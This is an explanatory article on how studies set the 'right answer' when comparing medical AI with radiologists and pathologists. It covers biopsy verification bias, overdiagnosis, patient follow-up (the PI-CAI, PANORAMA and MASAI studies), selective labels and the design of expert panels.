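A biopsy shows only what is in the sample. When a mass looks malignant on a scan and the tissue comes back benign, the doctors have to consider that the needle may have missed it. *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy* found 13 such mismatches in 766 breast biopsies, or 1.7%, after setting aside 46 samples of uncertain malignant potential.

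That number is small, but it includes only the results that didn't fit the radiologist's reading. If the AI had suspected cancer and the radiologist had not, a benign result from a misplaced needle would have matched the radiologist's reading and not been counted.

The prostate is harder to sample accurately. Doctors may take samples from the spots that looked suspicious to the radiologist on MRI, take about a dozen samples spread across the organ, or do both. If the AI suspected a different spot, only the spread-out samples can confirm it, and they may miss the tumour. The study then records the AI's correct finding as a false alarm, even though the patient had a biopsy.

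Examining the whole prostate after surgery avoids the sampling problem, but surgeons remove the prostate mainly from men already diagnosed with cancer, so these studies include few or no healthy men in whom to measure specificity. There is also no good evidence that using whole specimens instead of biopsy changes an AI's measured accuracy by much. *A Narrative Review of Artificial Intelligence in MRI-Guided Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* cites pooled areas under the curve of 0.85 for studies that used biopsy and 0.88 for those that used whole specimens, but the margins of uncertainty overlap almost entirely and the two sets of studies had different patients.

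### Whether pathologists agree

Even a good sample needs someone to interpret it. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of evidence about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast, highlights a 2015 US study by Elmore and colleagues for its size. The researchers collected one slide from each of 240 breast biopsies and gave 60 slides to each of 115 pathologists in eight states. Three experienced breast pathologists had already diagnosed the biopsies separately, then settled the reference diagnoses by discussion.

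Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the reference diagnosis. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 84% for DCIS, 87% for benign tissue and 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The pathologists gave 17% of the atypia samples a more serious diagnosis and 35% a milder one. Before the three panel members discussed the cases, all three had agreed on only three-quarters of them.

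These figures probably overstate the error rate in practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that the researchers chose difficult samples. The pathologists also had just one slide for each case. But more slides would not remove all of the inconsistency. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites work in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months and repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia.

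Elmore and colleagues followed this with a 2017 study of melanoma, a skin cancer. According to *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists from ten states each read a set of 48 of the study's 240 skin biopsies, then read the same set again at least eight months later. They could choose from more than 50 diagnostic terms. The study's classification scheme sorts such terms into five classes, which range from harmless moles to the deeper invasive melanomas, according to *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*. Agreement was good at both ends of the scale. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* reports 50% agreement in the middle, where pathologists had to choose between a severely abnormal mole and the thinnest kind of melanoma.

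The effect of pathologists' errors on a comparison between AI and experts depends on what the AI reads. If it reads scans, the pathologist's errors are mostly independent of the AI's and the radiologist's, so they narrow the measured gap between the two but leave the better one ahead overall. If the AI reads the biopsy slides, the pathologist's diagnosis is just another expert label, and a claim that the AI outperforms pathologists needs a standard that doesn't depend on reading the slide.

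### Whether the disease would have mattered

Even when a biopsy correctly identifies cancer, using it as the standard can mislead about whether the AI or the experts are more useful. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding them is overdiagnosis. The patient goes through worry and treatment without benefit, but an accuracy study counts the finding as a success.

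Counting harmless cancers can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, the AI flags 80 of 100 cancers and the radiologist flags 70. Suppose everyone has a biopsy, so there is no verification bias, but 20 of the cancers are harmless. If the AI flags 18 of those and the radiologist flags six, then the radiologist has found 64 of the 80 cancers that matter and the AI has found 62.

What pathologists count as cancer also changes over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined 20-year-old skin samples without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. The diagnosis can depend on the pathologist's specialty too. On borderline samples, pathologists who specialise in skin were more likely than general surgical pathologists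 to diagnose a thin melanoma rather than a mole. An AI that flagged all of these growths as melanoma would have appeared to overdiagnose melanoma when judged against one set of labels and to perform excellently when judged against another.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch drew the broad conclusion from this kind of evidence that cancer has no gold standard. A pathologist judges how cells look at one moment, but the patient needs to know how they will behave over the years. Pathologists can't see that future behavior, and they disagree even about how the cells look. An AI trained on their diagnoses would apply the same threshold faster and more consistently, and could add to overdiagnosis without being any closer to the truth.

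Adamson and Welch are right about borderline lesions, but their argument is much weaker for plainly invasive cancers, where pathologists agreed with the reference 96% of the time even on a test set chosen to be hard. Researchers can also define the target condition to exclude most of the harmless disease. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) counted only tumours of grade group 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI got no credit for flagging a man with a grade group 1 tumour, so it could not outperform radiologists by finding more of the mildest cancers. This does not fully answer Adamson and Welch, because a pathologist assigns the grade, and the step from 1 to 2 is itself a judgement.

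### Two large comparisons that combined tissue with follow-up

PI-CAI and PANORAMA, a similar study of pancreatic CT scans, are among the largest comparisons of AI with radiologists that do not rely on expert labels. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PANORAMA. Both studies registered their plans in advance and kept the test scans from the AI developers.

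| | PI-CAI | PANORAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries | 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries |
| Cases read by both sides | 400, of which 133 had significant prostate cancer | 391, of which 144 had pancreatic cancer |
| Standard for having cancer | Histology | Histology |
| Standard for not having it | At least three years of follow-up, plus histology for men who had a biopsy | Histology, at least three years of follow-up, or both |
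| Negatives that rested on follow-up alone | 72 of 267 (27%) | No split in the published abstract |
| Area under the curve, AI and radiologists | 0.91 and 0.86 | 0.92 and 0.88 |

In PI-CAI, when the AI was set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4%, it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms than they did. It also flagged 20% fewer men with grade 1 tumours, so its advantage did not come from overdiagnosis.

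The breakdown of negatives comes from *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, in which Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024) used the same 400 scans to compare two kinds of MRI. They acknowledge verification bias, because the original MRI reading had guided the decision to biopsy. The bias is milder than in most studies of this type, because 122 of the 194 men whose original scan was clear had tissue taken anyway. The other 72 were concentrated at two of the four centres. At Nijmegen, these men made up 57% of those without significant cancer, while at Twente and Groningen every man had tissue taken.

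The AI outperformed the 62 study radiologists even though the remaining verification bias probably worked against it. If the AI flagged a cancer that the original radiologist had overlooked and that did not surface during follow-up, the study would count it as a false alarm. The study radiologists had not ordered the biopsies, but they were more likely than the AI to overlook the same things as a colleague.

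Saha and colleagues' second test had a different result. It compared the AI with the original readings of 1,000 scans, made in routine practice by radiologists who knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9% and the radiologists' was 69.0%. The researchers report that they could not confirm that the AI was no more than five points worse, although the lower limit they give for the difference, four points worse, is inside that margin. As in the worked example, the radiologists' readings had influenced who got a biopsy. The AI could therefore have been somewhat better than the radiologists despite the tie, but this comparison can't show that it was.

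The AI again outperformed radiologists working under test conditions in a later study. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, gave 61 readers 360 other scans from the PI-CAI collection. The AI alone had an area under the curve of 0.947, compared with 0.882 for the readers without its help. The standard had the same weakness as before, because 61 of the 238 negatives (26%) were based on follow-up alone.

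PANORAMA probably relied more heavily on follow-up. PANORAMA's *Data Splits* calls for histology in negative patients who had some other growth in the pancreas, such as a cyst, but patients with a normal-looking pancreas would have had nothing to sample. Follow-up is also a better standard here, though, because pancreatic cancer is so aggressive that an overlooked tumour is unlikely to stay hidden for three years. At a threshold close to routine practice, with specificity equal at 73.8%, the AI missed 13 of the 144 cancers and the radiologists missed 21, according to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*.

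PANORAMA included few small tumours. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, praise its reference standard but point out that the median tumour was 30.7 mm across and that only 6% were at the earliest stage, T1. They also note that the radiologists had no clinical history or earlier scans. In PI-CAI, the AI's lead disappeared against radiologists who had that kind of information. Small tumours were scarce in PANORAMA partly because it required histology. A tumour could be included only after doctors had found and sampled it, and pancreatic cancers are usually large by the time they are found. PANORAMA therefore provides good evidence that the AI is better at detecting the cancers doctors now diagnose, but much less evidence about the small ones that surgery has the best chance of curing.

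## Following patients to see who was right

PI-CAI and PANORAMA both relied on follow-up for patients who had no tissue taken. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks usually keeps growing until it causes symptoms or shows up on a later scan. Once doctors have diagnosed it, researchers can check whether the AI or the radiologists flagged it on the original scan.

Follow-up can correct the results of a study that biopsied only the patients the radiologist flagged. In the earlier example, the radiologist flagged 70 of 100 cancers and the AI flagged 80, with 65 in common, but the study measured a sensitivity of 100% for the radiologist and 93% for the AI. Suppose the researchers follow every patient, and 20 of the 30 cancers the radiologist missed are later diagnosed, including 12 that the AI had flagged. Of the 90 cancers now known, the radiologist flagged 70, a sensitivity of 78%, and the AI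 flagged 65 + 12 = 77, or 86%.

Both figures are still too high, because ten cancers never surfaced. The comparison is also still biased towards the radiologist, because the five cancers that only the radiologist flagged went straight to biopsy, while the 15 that only the AI flagged were counted only if they surfaced without anyone looking for them. Three did not. The AI scores higher only if more than five of those 15 surface during follow-up, so a study with a short follow-up could still wrongly rank the radiologist above the AI.

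Real screening data show the same shift. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI with radiologists on 249,402 mammograms from southern Denmark, where two radiologists assess each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. The researchers followed the women for 24 months to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. They set the AI's cut-off so its overall sensitivity would match that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram.

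| | Cancers | Flagged by the first reader | Flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,476 | 1,252 (85%) | 1,166 (79%) |
| Interval cancers | 557 | 39 (7%) | 126 (23%) |
| All | 2,033 | 1,291 (63.5%) | 1,292 (63.6%) |

If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at screening, the AI would have looked six percentage points less sensitive than the first readers. With interval cancers included, the two were level on sensitivity, though the AI raised slightly more false alarms (its specificity was 97.5%, against 97.7% for the readers). Even this comparison may understate the AI's accuracy, because the researchers ran it on old mammograms. A radiologist's flag could lead to a biopsy, but nobody examined the women whom only the AI had flagged.

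### Choosing the event and the length of follow-up

The event used to judge who was right should have few causes other than the target condition. For cancer detection, this is usually a later diagnosis confirmed by tissue. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, another analysis from the same Danish region, counted a woman as having cancer if a pathologist confirmed it and as healthy if she remained free of cancer during 24 months of follow-up. By that standard, the first reader had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and two readers with arbitration had 73.9%.

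Death from the disease is harder to dispute than a diagnosis and matters more to the patient, but it is rarer and comes later, so a study that measures deaths needs thousands of patients and often more than a decade. By then, the AI it tested may be obsolete. Researchers can shorten the wait by running a new AI on old scans or slides from patients whose outcomes are already known.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the disease becomes apparent. A blocked heart artery can cause harm within days, so 30 days may be enough. Breast screening studies often wait until the next screen, about two years later. PI-CAI and PANORAMA required at least three years of follow-up, which is ample for pancreatic cancer but may be too short for a slow-growing prostate tumour.

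If the researchers stop too early, slow tumours remain undetected, and an AI's correct flag is counted as a false alarm. If they wait too long, they count tumours that did not exist at the time of the scan as misses. Suppose ten of the 900 healthy people in the example develop a new cancer before follow-up ends. Each reader wrongly flagged a tenth of the healthy people, so each probably flagged about one of these ten by luck. The radiologist's sensitivity falls from 78% to 71% and the AI's from 86% to 78%. New cancers lower both scores but barely affect the comparison, so for comparing two readers, a follow-up period that is somewhat too long does less harm than one that is too short.

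Some patients also move away, change hospitals or stop answering letters. Counting them as healthy can be badly wrong. If another hospital diagnoses four of the 12 surfacing cancers that the AI had flagged, and the researchers never hear of them, the AI's measured lead shrinks from eight points to less than four.

| What the researchers count | Radiologist's sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
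| All 100 cancers (the truth) | 70% | 80% |
| Only cancers found by biopsying the radiologist's flags | 100% | 93% |
| Those plus 20 that surface later | 78% | 86% |
| The same, but four of the AI's finds surface elsewhere | 81% | 85% |
| The 20 that surface later plus ten new cancers | 71% | 78% |

National cancer and death registers reduce this problem because they record events at any hospital. But they don't record symptoms, so a study of pain or disability depends on patients coming back. A ten-year US study of knee arthritis was missing data for 10% of participants at the one-year visit and 35% at the eight-year visit (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023, *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*).

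Survival analysis handles these patients better than dropping them or calling them healthy. It counts each person as free of the event up to the last contact and treats what happened afterwards as unknown, which statisticians call censoring. It assumes that people who leave are as likely to have the event later as similar people who stay. That would be false if, for example, patients with worsening symptoms moved to a specialist centre.

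### Telling a missed cancer from a new one

When a woman is diagnosed with breast cancer 18 months after a clear mammogram, the mammogram was misread only if the tumour was visible on it. The tumour may instead have been present but invisible, or may not have existed yet.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancer. Two experienced breast radiologists agreed on whether each mammogram showed no signs of cancer, minimal signs, or a visible cancer that the first readers had missed. They also checked whether the AI had marked the right place.

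The check on location matters because an AI can give a high score for the wrong reason. It might mark a harmless cyst in one breast of a woman who later develops cancer in the other. It might also respond to features that make future cancer more likely, such as dense tissue, without having found a tumour. Such a score could help decide whom to screen more often, but it doesn't show that the AI detected cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of 115,973 cases, measured sensitivity separately by woman, breast and lesion. The AI was more sensitive than the first reader by both woman and breast, so marking the wrong breast does not explain its higher sensitivity. It also recalled more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

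When experts sort old mammograms, the correct answers again depend on their opinion, and they now know that cancer followed. A faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows where the tumour appeared. Researchers can limit the effect of hindsight by mixing in mammograms from women who stayed healthy and not telling the experts which are which. They can also report results with and without the doubtful cases.

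A high AI score on an earlier mammogram is also weak evidence unless the researchers report how often healthy women get the same score. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave its top score, 10 out of 10, to 40.0% of 305 interval cancers. Flagging every mammogram with that score might have caught those cancers earlier, but it would also have flagged about 9% of mammograms with no cancer, compared with the 2.4% that the first reader wrongly flagged. With the cut-off raised to match the reader's specificity, the AI found 68.3% of all the cancers and the reader 68.6%.

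### The MASAI trial

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers used AI when women came for mammography screening, then tracked who developed interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

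Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

Random assignment removes the disadvantage that the AI had in Denmark. In both groups, a flag that the radiologists upheld led to further tests, and a missed cancer had to be discovered later without them.

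| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 12% lower, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that range was just under the limit, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the rates amount to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

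Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in sensitivity (*p* = 0.031), but sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers. In this trial, it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group. So the AI group had roughly 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

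Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of cancers in the two groups, so most of the extra cancers in the AI group must have counterparts in the control group that had not been found by the end of follow-up. Some of those would be found at the next screening round, so the control group's true sensitivity would be lower than 73.8% and the benefit of AI larger than it looks. Others might never cause harm, and finding them would be overdiagnosis. Follow-up to the next screen can't distinguish between the two. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, the confined kind that causes most of the worry about overdiagnosis.

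MASAI compared radiologists using an AI to pairs of radiologists working without one. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show how accurate the AI would be alone or whether it is better than a radiologist. The AI both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious findings, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

The ScreenTrustCAD study came closer to testing the AI by itself. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Doctors could therefore investigate women whom only the AI had flagged, although the radiologists at the meeting could still dismiss the flag.

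### Testing the experts' own grading scale

Follow-up can also test how well experts' grades serve their purpose. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the Gleason system, which sorts the tumour's growth patterns by how abnormal they look and combines them into a grade group from 1 to 5. An AI scored on its agreement with these grades can't beat the pathologists. But the grades are meant to predict how dangerous the cancer is, so researchers can check whether the AI's grades or the pathologists' grades better predict which patients later die.

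Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, tested an AI this way on slides from men who had their prostates removed in Graz, Austria. They trained the AI on slides from other institutions, using pathologists' annotations of 112 million small image patches. It learned to label each patch as healthy tissue or as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. A statistical model then turned the percentages of patterns 4 and 5 into a risk score. The researchers compared this score with pathologists' grades for the 1,517 men who had a grade on file. Half of these men had at least 11 years of follow-up, and national death certificates showed that 53 of the men had died of prostate cancer.

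The researchers compared the grades using the C-index, which resembles the area under the ROC curve but allows for censoring. Among pairs of patients in which one is known to have died of the cancer sooner, it measures how often that patient had the higher predicted risk. The AI scored 0.87 and the pathologists 0.79, an improvement of 0.08 (uncertainty range 0.01 to 0.15). Of the 436 men whom pathologists had placed in grade groups 3 to 5, the AI put 181 in its two lowest risk groups, and none of those 181 died of prostate cancer.

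The AI had two advantages. Its score was continuous, while the pathologists used only five grades, so many pairs of patients tied on grade. When the researchers divided the AI's scores into five groups matching the sizes of the pathologists' grade groups, its C-index was 0.85, and the lower confidence limit for its improvement over the pathologists was 0.00. The researchers had also fitted the weights in the risk score to deaths among the same men. They left each man out when calculating his own score, and with only two weights there was little room for overfitting. The pathologists' grades came from routine reports at one hospital, some written under older versions of the Gleason rules, so the study doesn't show that the AI outperforms specialists in prostate pathology.

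Later researchers have used outcomes to replace the Gleason scale as well as to test it. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* used data from 2,647 men with at least ten years of follow-up to develop a scale with four risk groups, which predicted outcomes better than the current five grades. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* recommends skipping the experts' scale and training AI directly on what happened to patients. It cites a model by Esteva and colleagues that had an area under the curve of 0.83 for predicting whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within five years. Even so, the validation studies described in *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy*, a July 2026 review of automated grading, still measured agreement with expert pathologists.

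In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues used a different kind of outcome, the knee pain that patients reported. Radiologists grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, but many people with bad-looking knees have little pain and many with normal-looking knees have a lot. Black patients in the US report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or the grade misses something inside the knee.

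The researchers trained an AI to predict each patient's pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Differences in the radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of that gap, and differences in the AI's prediction for 43%. According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, such work is rare because X-rays matched to patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, which every hospital has.

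The AI still predicted individual patients' pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Predicting pain better than a grade that predicts it poorly is different from diagnosing arthritis better than radiologists do.

When Hill and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with X-rays from the same ten-year study, their model explained 14% of the variation. It also caught 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But with nearly the same pain threshold, the model flagged 62% of painful knees overall and 39% of the rest, so the 56% is less impressive than it sounds.

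Some of the same researchers then found a more serious problem. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from these knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, although nothing in a knee reveals either. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models relied on clues such as the clinic and its equipment, and when the researchers blocked one clue, the models used another. If one clinic recruited more people in pain, an AI could predict pain by recognising the clinic's X-ray machine.

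Pierson and colleagues had looked for this and found no sign that their AI relied on a feature specific to one site. The AI also predicted pain among patients of the same race and income. So the bean result doesn't refute theirs, but it is a good reason to repeat the test on X-rays from hospitals that had no part in the original study. Judging an AI by patient outcomes prevents it from getting credit for copying radiologists' mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that it relies on signs of the disease.

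### When treatment prevents the outcome

A correct diagnosis often leads to treatment, and successful treatment prevents the event that would have proved the diagnosis right. This can make an AI look better than an equally good expert.

In a hypothetical group of 100 men with aggressive prostate cancer, 40% would die of it without further treatment and 20% would die with treatment. A pathologist and an AI each recognise aggressive cancer in 60 of the men, and their errors are independent. Doctors treat the 60 men the pathologist recognises, and 12 of them die. Of the 40 the pathologist misses, 16 die. The pathologist therefore recognises 12 of the 28 men who die, or 43%. Because the AI's errors are independent of the pathologist's and it has no influence on treatment, it recognises 60% of the men in each group and about 17 of the 28 who die, or 60%. The pathologist scores worse only because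 treatment saved some of the men the pathologist had identified.

This bias could have helped the AI in Graz, where doctors deciding on further treatment had the pathologists' grades but not the AI's. Wulczyn and colleagues chose surgical patients partly because treatment varies much more among men who have only had a biopsy. They also repeated the comparison among the 1,327 men with no known treatment after surgery, and the AI's lead was the same, 0.85 to 0.77. Treatment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but it could still explain part of it. The records covered treatment only at the hospital that had operated. Men with a high grade whom doctors left untreated may also have had other signs that their cancer was less dangerous, which would make the pathologists' grades look less accurate than they were.

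Slides or scans from an old randomised trial of treatment are a better source, because the experts' opinion didn't determine who was treated. Researchers can therefore compare the AI and the experts within the untreated group. Where no such trial exists, a diagnosis confirmed by tissue is often a safer outcome to use than death, because treatment given after the diagnosis can't change it.

### When doctors decide whose outcome is known

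Many outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and verification bias in biopsy studies is one form of it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied it in emergency patients who might be having a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries of the heart).

The researchers used data from 246,265 visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or an X-ray of the heart's arteries after 2.9% of visits, and about one in seven of those tested were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained an algorithm on 16,405 pieces of information, such as age, past diagnoses and earlier lab results, to predict which tests would find a blockage. It worked well among new patients whom doctors had tested. In the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, 1%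 of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth.

The algorithm also assigned a high risk to many patients whom doctors had not tested, and the doctors had often been right to disagree with it. If its predictions were correct, doctors had missed 2,738 blockages in a set of patients where testing had found only 266, which the researchers considered implausible. Doctors can see whether a patient is sweating or grey in the face, and they often have an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the algorithm did not have. When the researchers added the ECG to the model for patients who had one available, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for every one of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

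Selective labels can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. Counting untested patients as healthy favours the doctors, as in the biopsy example. Filling in the missing results with the AI's predictions favours the AI, because it counts the doctors' good judgement as error.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoided both mistakes by using the algorithm only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged. They looked for events that could show up whether or not doctors had tested for a blockage: death, a dangerous heart rhythm, or a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. The average among untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But among the 0.15% of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event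 and 3.3% died.

Doctors might have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. They would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, so the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an ECG. Of these, 4.3% had an event, still more than twice the threshold. The true rate may be higher, because although deaths came from a national register, the hospital's records included non-fatal events only if the patient returned to the same health system.

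The timing of a patient's arrival provided a further check, because some shifts of emergency staff tested more patients than others and patients arrived during one shift or another largely by chance. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. For patients as a whole, more testing made no detectable difference.

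Together these results are good evidence that the algorithm identified patients whom doctors had wrongly left untested. They don't show that it would outperform the doctors if it made every decision, because it lacked the ECG and other information the doctors had. The comparison between shifts also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested, even those the algorithm rated as high risk.

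## Building a panel of experts to settle the label

For some conditions, researchers have no tissue sample or later event to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors rarely biopsy a rash, for example, and a brief abnormal heart rhythm may leave no evidence except a recording. Researchers often ask a group of experts to decide each of these cases.

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used a panel to settle the diagnosis, most often for psychiatric, heart and lung conditions. The panels reached their decisions in 17 different ways, and 83% of the studies left out key information about the procedure. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 items that a panel study should report, and found that 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 still omitted a third of them on average.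 The missing details matter because they determine whether a panel could recognise that the AI was right and the experts it was compared with were wrong.

### Who sits on the panel, and how many

Panel members should know more about the target condition than the experts being compared with the AI, and none of those experts should sit on the panel. Bertens and colleagues advise covering every relevant specialty and having the same people judge all the cases. If the same people can't judge every case, one member or one specialty can stay constant across panels.

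An odd number of members prevents tied votes. Panels in the review most often had two members, who need another way to settle disagreements.

Voting can correct many errors. Suppose three panel members are each right on 85% of scans and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61.4% of scans, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 32.5%. The majority is therefore right on 93.9%, so the vote cuts the error rate from 15% to about 6%.

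Now suppose that every member misreads the same 10% of scans, perhaps because a rib hides the tumour. Each member is still wrong on 15% of scans in total, but voting can't correct the two-thirds of those errors that they all share.

| Members voting | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if two-thirds of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
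| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

With shared errors, no panel, however large, gets past 90%. If the members shared all their errors, the vote would be no better than a single reader.

Some images mislead nearly everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists diagnosed two sets of close-up skin images, one that every AI model in the study had classified correctly and one that the models had consistently got wrong. The dermatologists were reliable on the first set and much worse on the second, where they did not recognise a single basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. More dermatologists with the same training, looking at the same images, would probably not have helped.

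Members also need clear instructions. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 people who worked on medical imaging AI at Google. One team found that half its experts had understood a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the data useless. Small changes in wording also matter. If the aim is to miss as little as possible, a radiology specialist advised asking experts whether a condition can be ruled out, rather than how confident they are that it may be present. The teams learned to write guidelines with the experts and try them on a few cases before the main labeling.

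### Reading alone, then voting or conferring

Each member should record an answer before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise a senior or forceful colleague can sway the group, and the researchers can't measure how much the members disagreed. *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, a study of a blood test, kept its three panel members from seeing one another's labels for this reason and took the majority answer. More than half of the studies Bertens and colleagues reviewed did not report whether members first judged the cases alone.

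When panel members disagree, researchers can take the majority answer, accept a finding if any member reports it, or have the members discuss the case. The best choice depends on why they disagree. Suppose each of three radiologists independently notices a certain kind of faint fracture 40% of the time. A majority will report it only 35% of the time, less often than one radiologist alone, but at least one of the three will report it 78% of the time. However, accepting any member's finding also produces more false positives. If each radiologist reports a fracture on 2% of films that have none, the any-member rule mislabels 5.9% of those films and the majority rule 0.1%. The any-member rule therefore suits findings that experts often miss but rarely report when they are absent.

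Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared all three methods on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists, drawn from a pool of nine, read each film. The members of each panel then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The researchers measured how well the two panels agreed on a scale from 0 (no reliable agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

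| Finding | Two single readers | Majority votes | Any member reports it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked one, and they nearly always accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. For fluid in the lungs, they mostly disagreed about how much haze should count, and discussion helped them settle on a threshold. Agreement on nodules was slightly worse with discussion than with voting, because one panel became more likely to answer "maybe". Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-member rule for fractures, discussion with agreed thresholds for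 fluid and enlarged hearts, and a majority vote for cloudy areas and nodules, though they say the last two may need another kind of scan.

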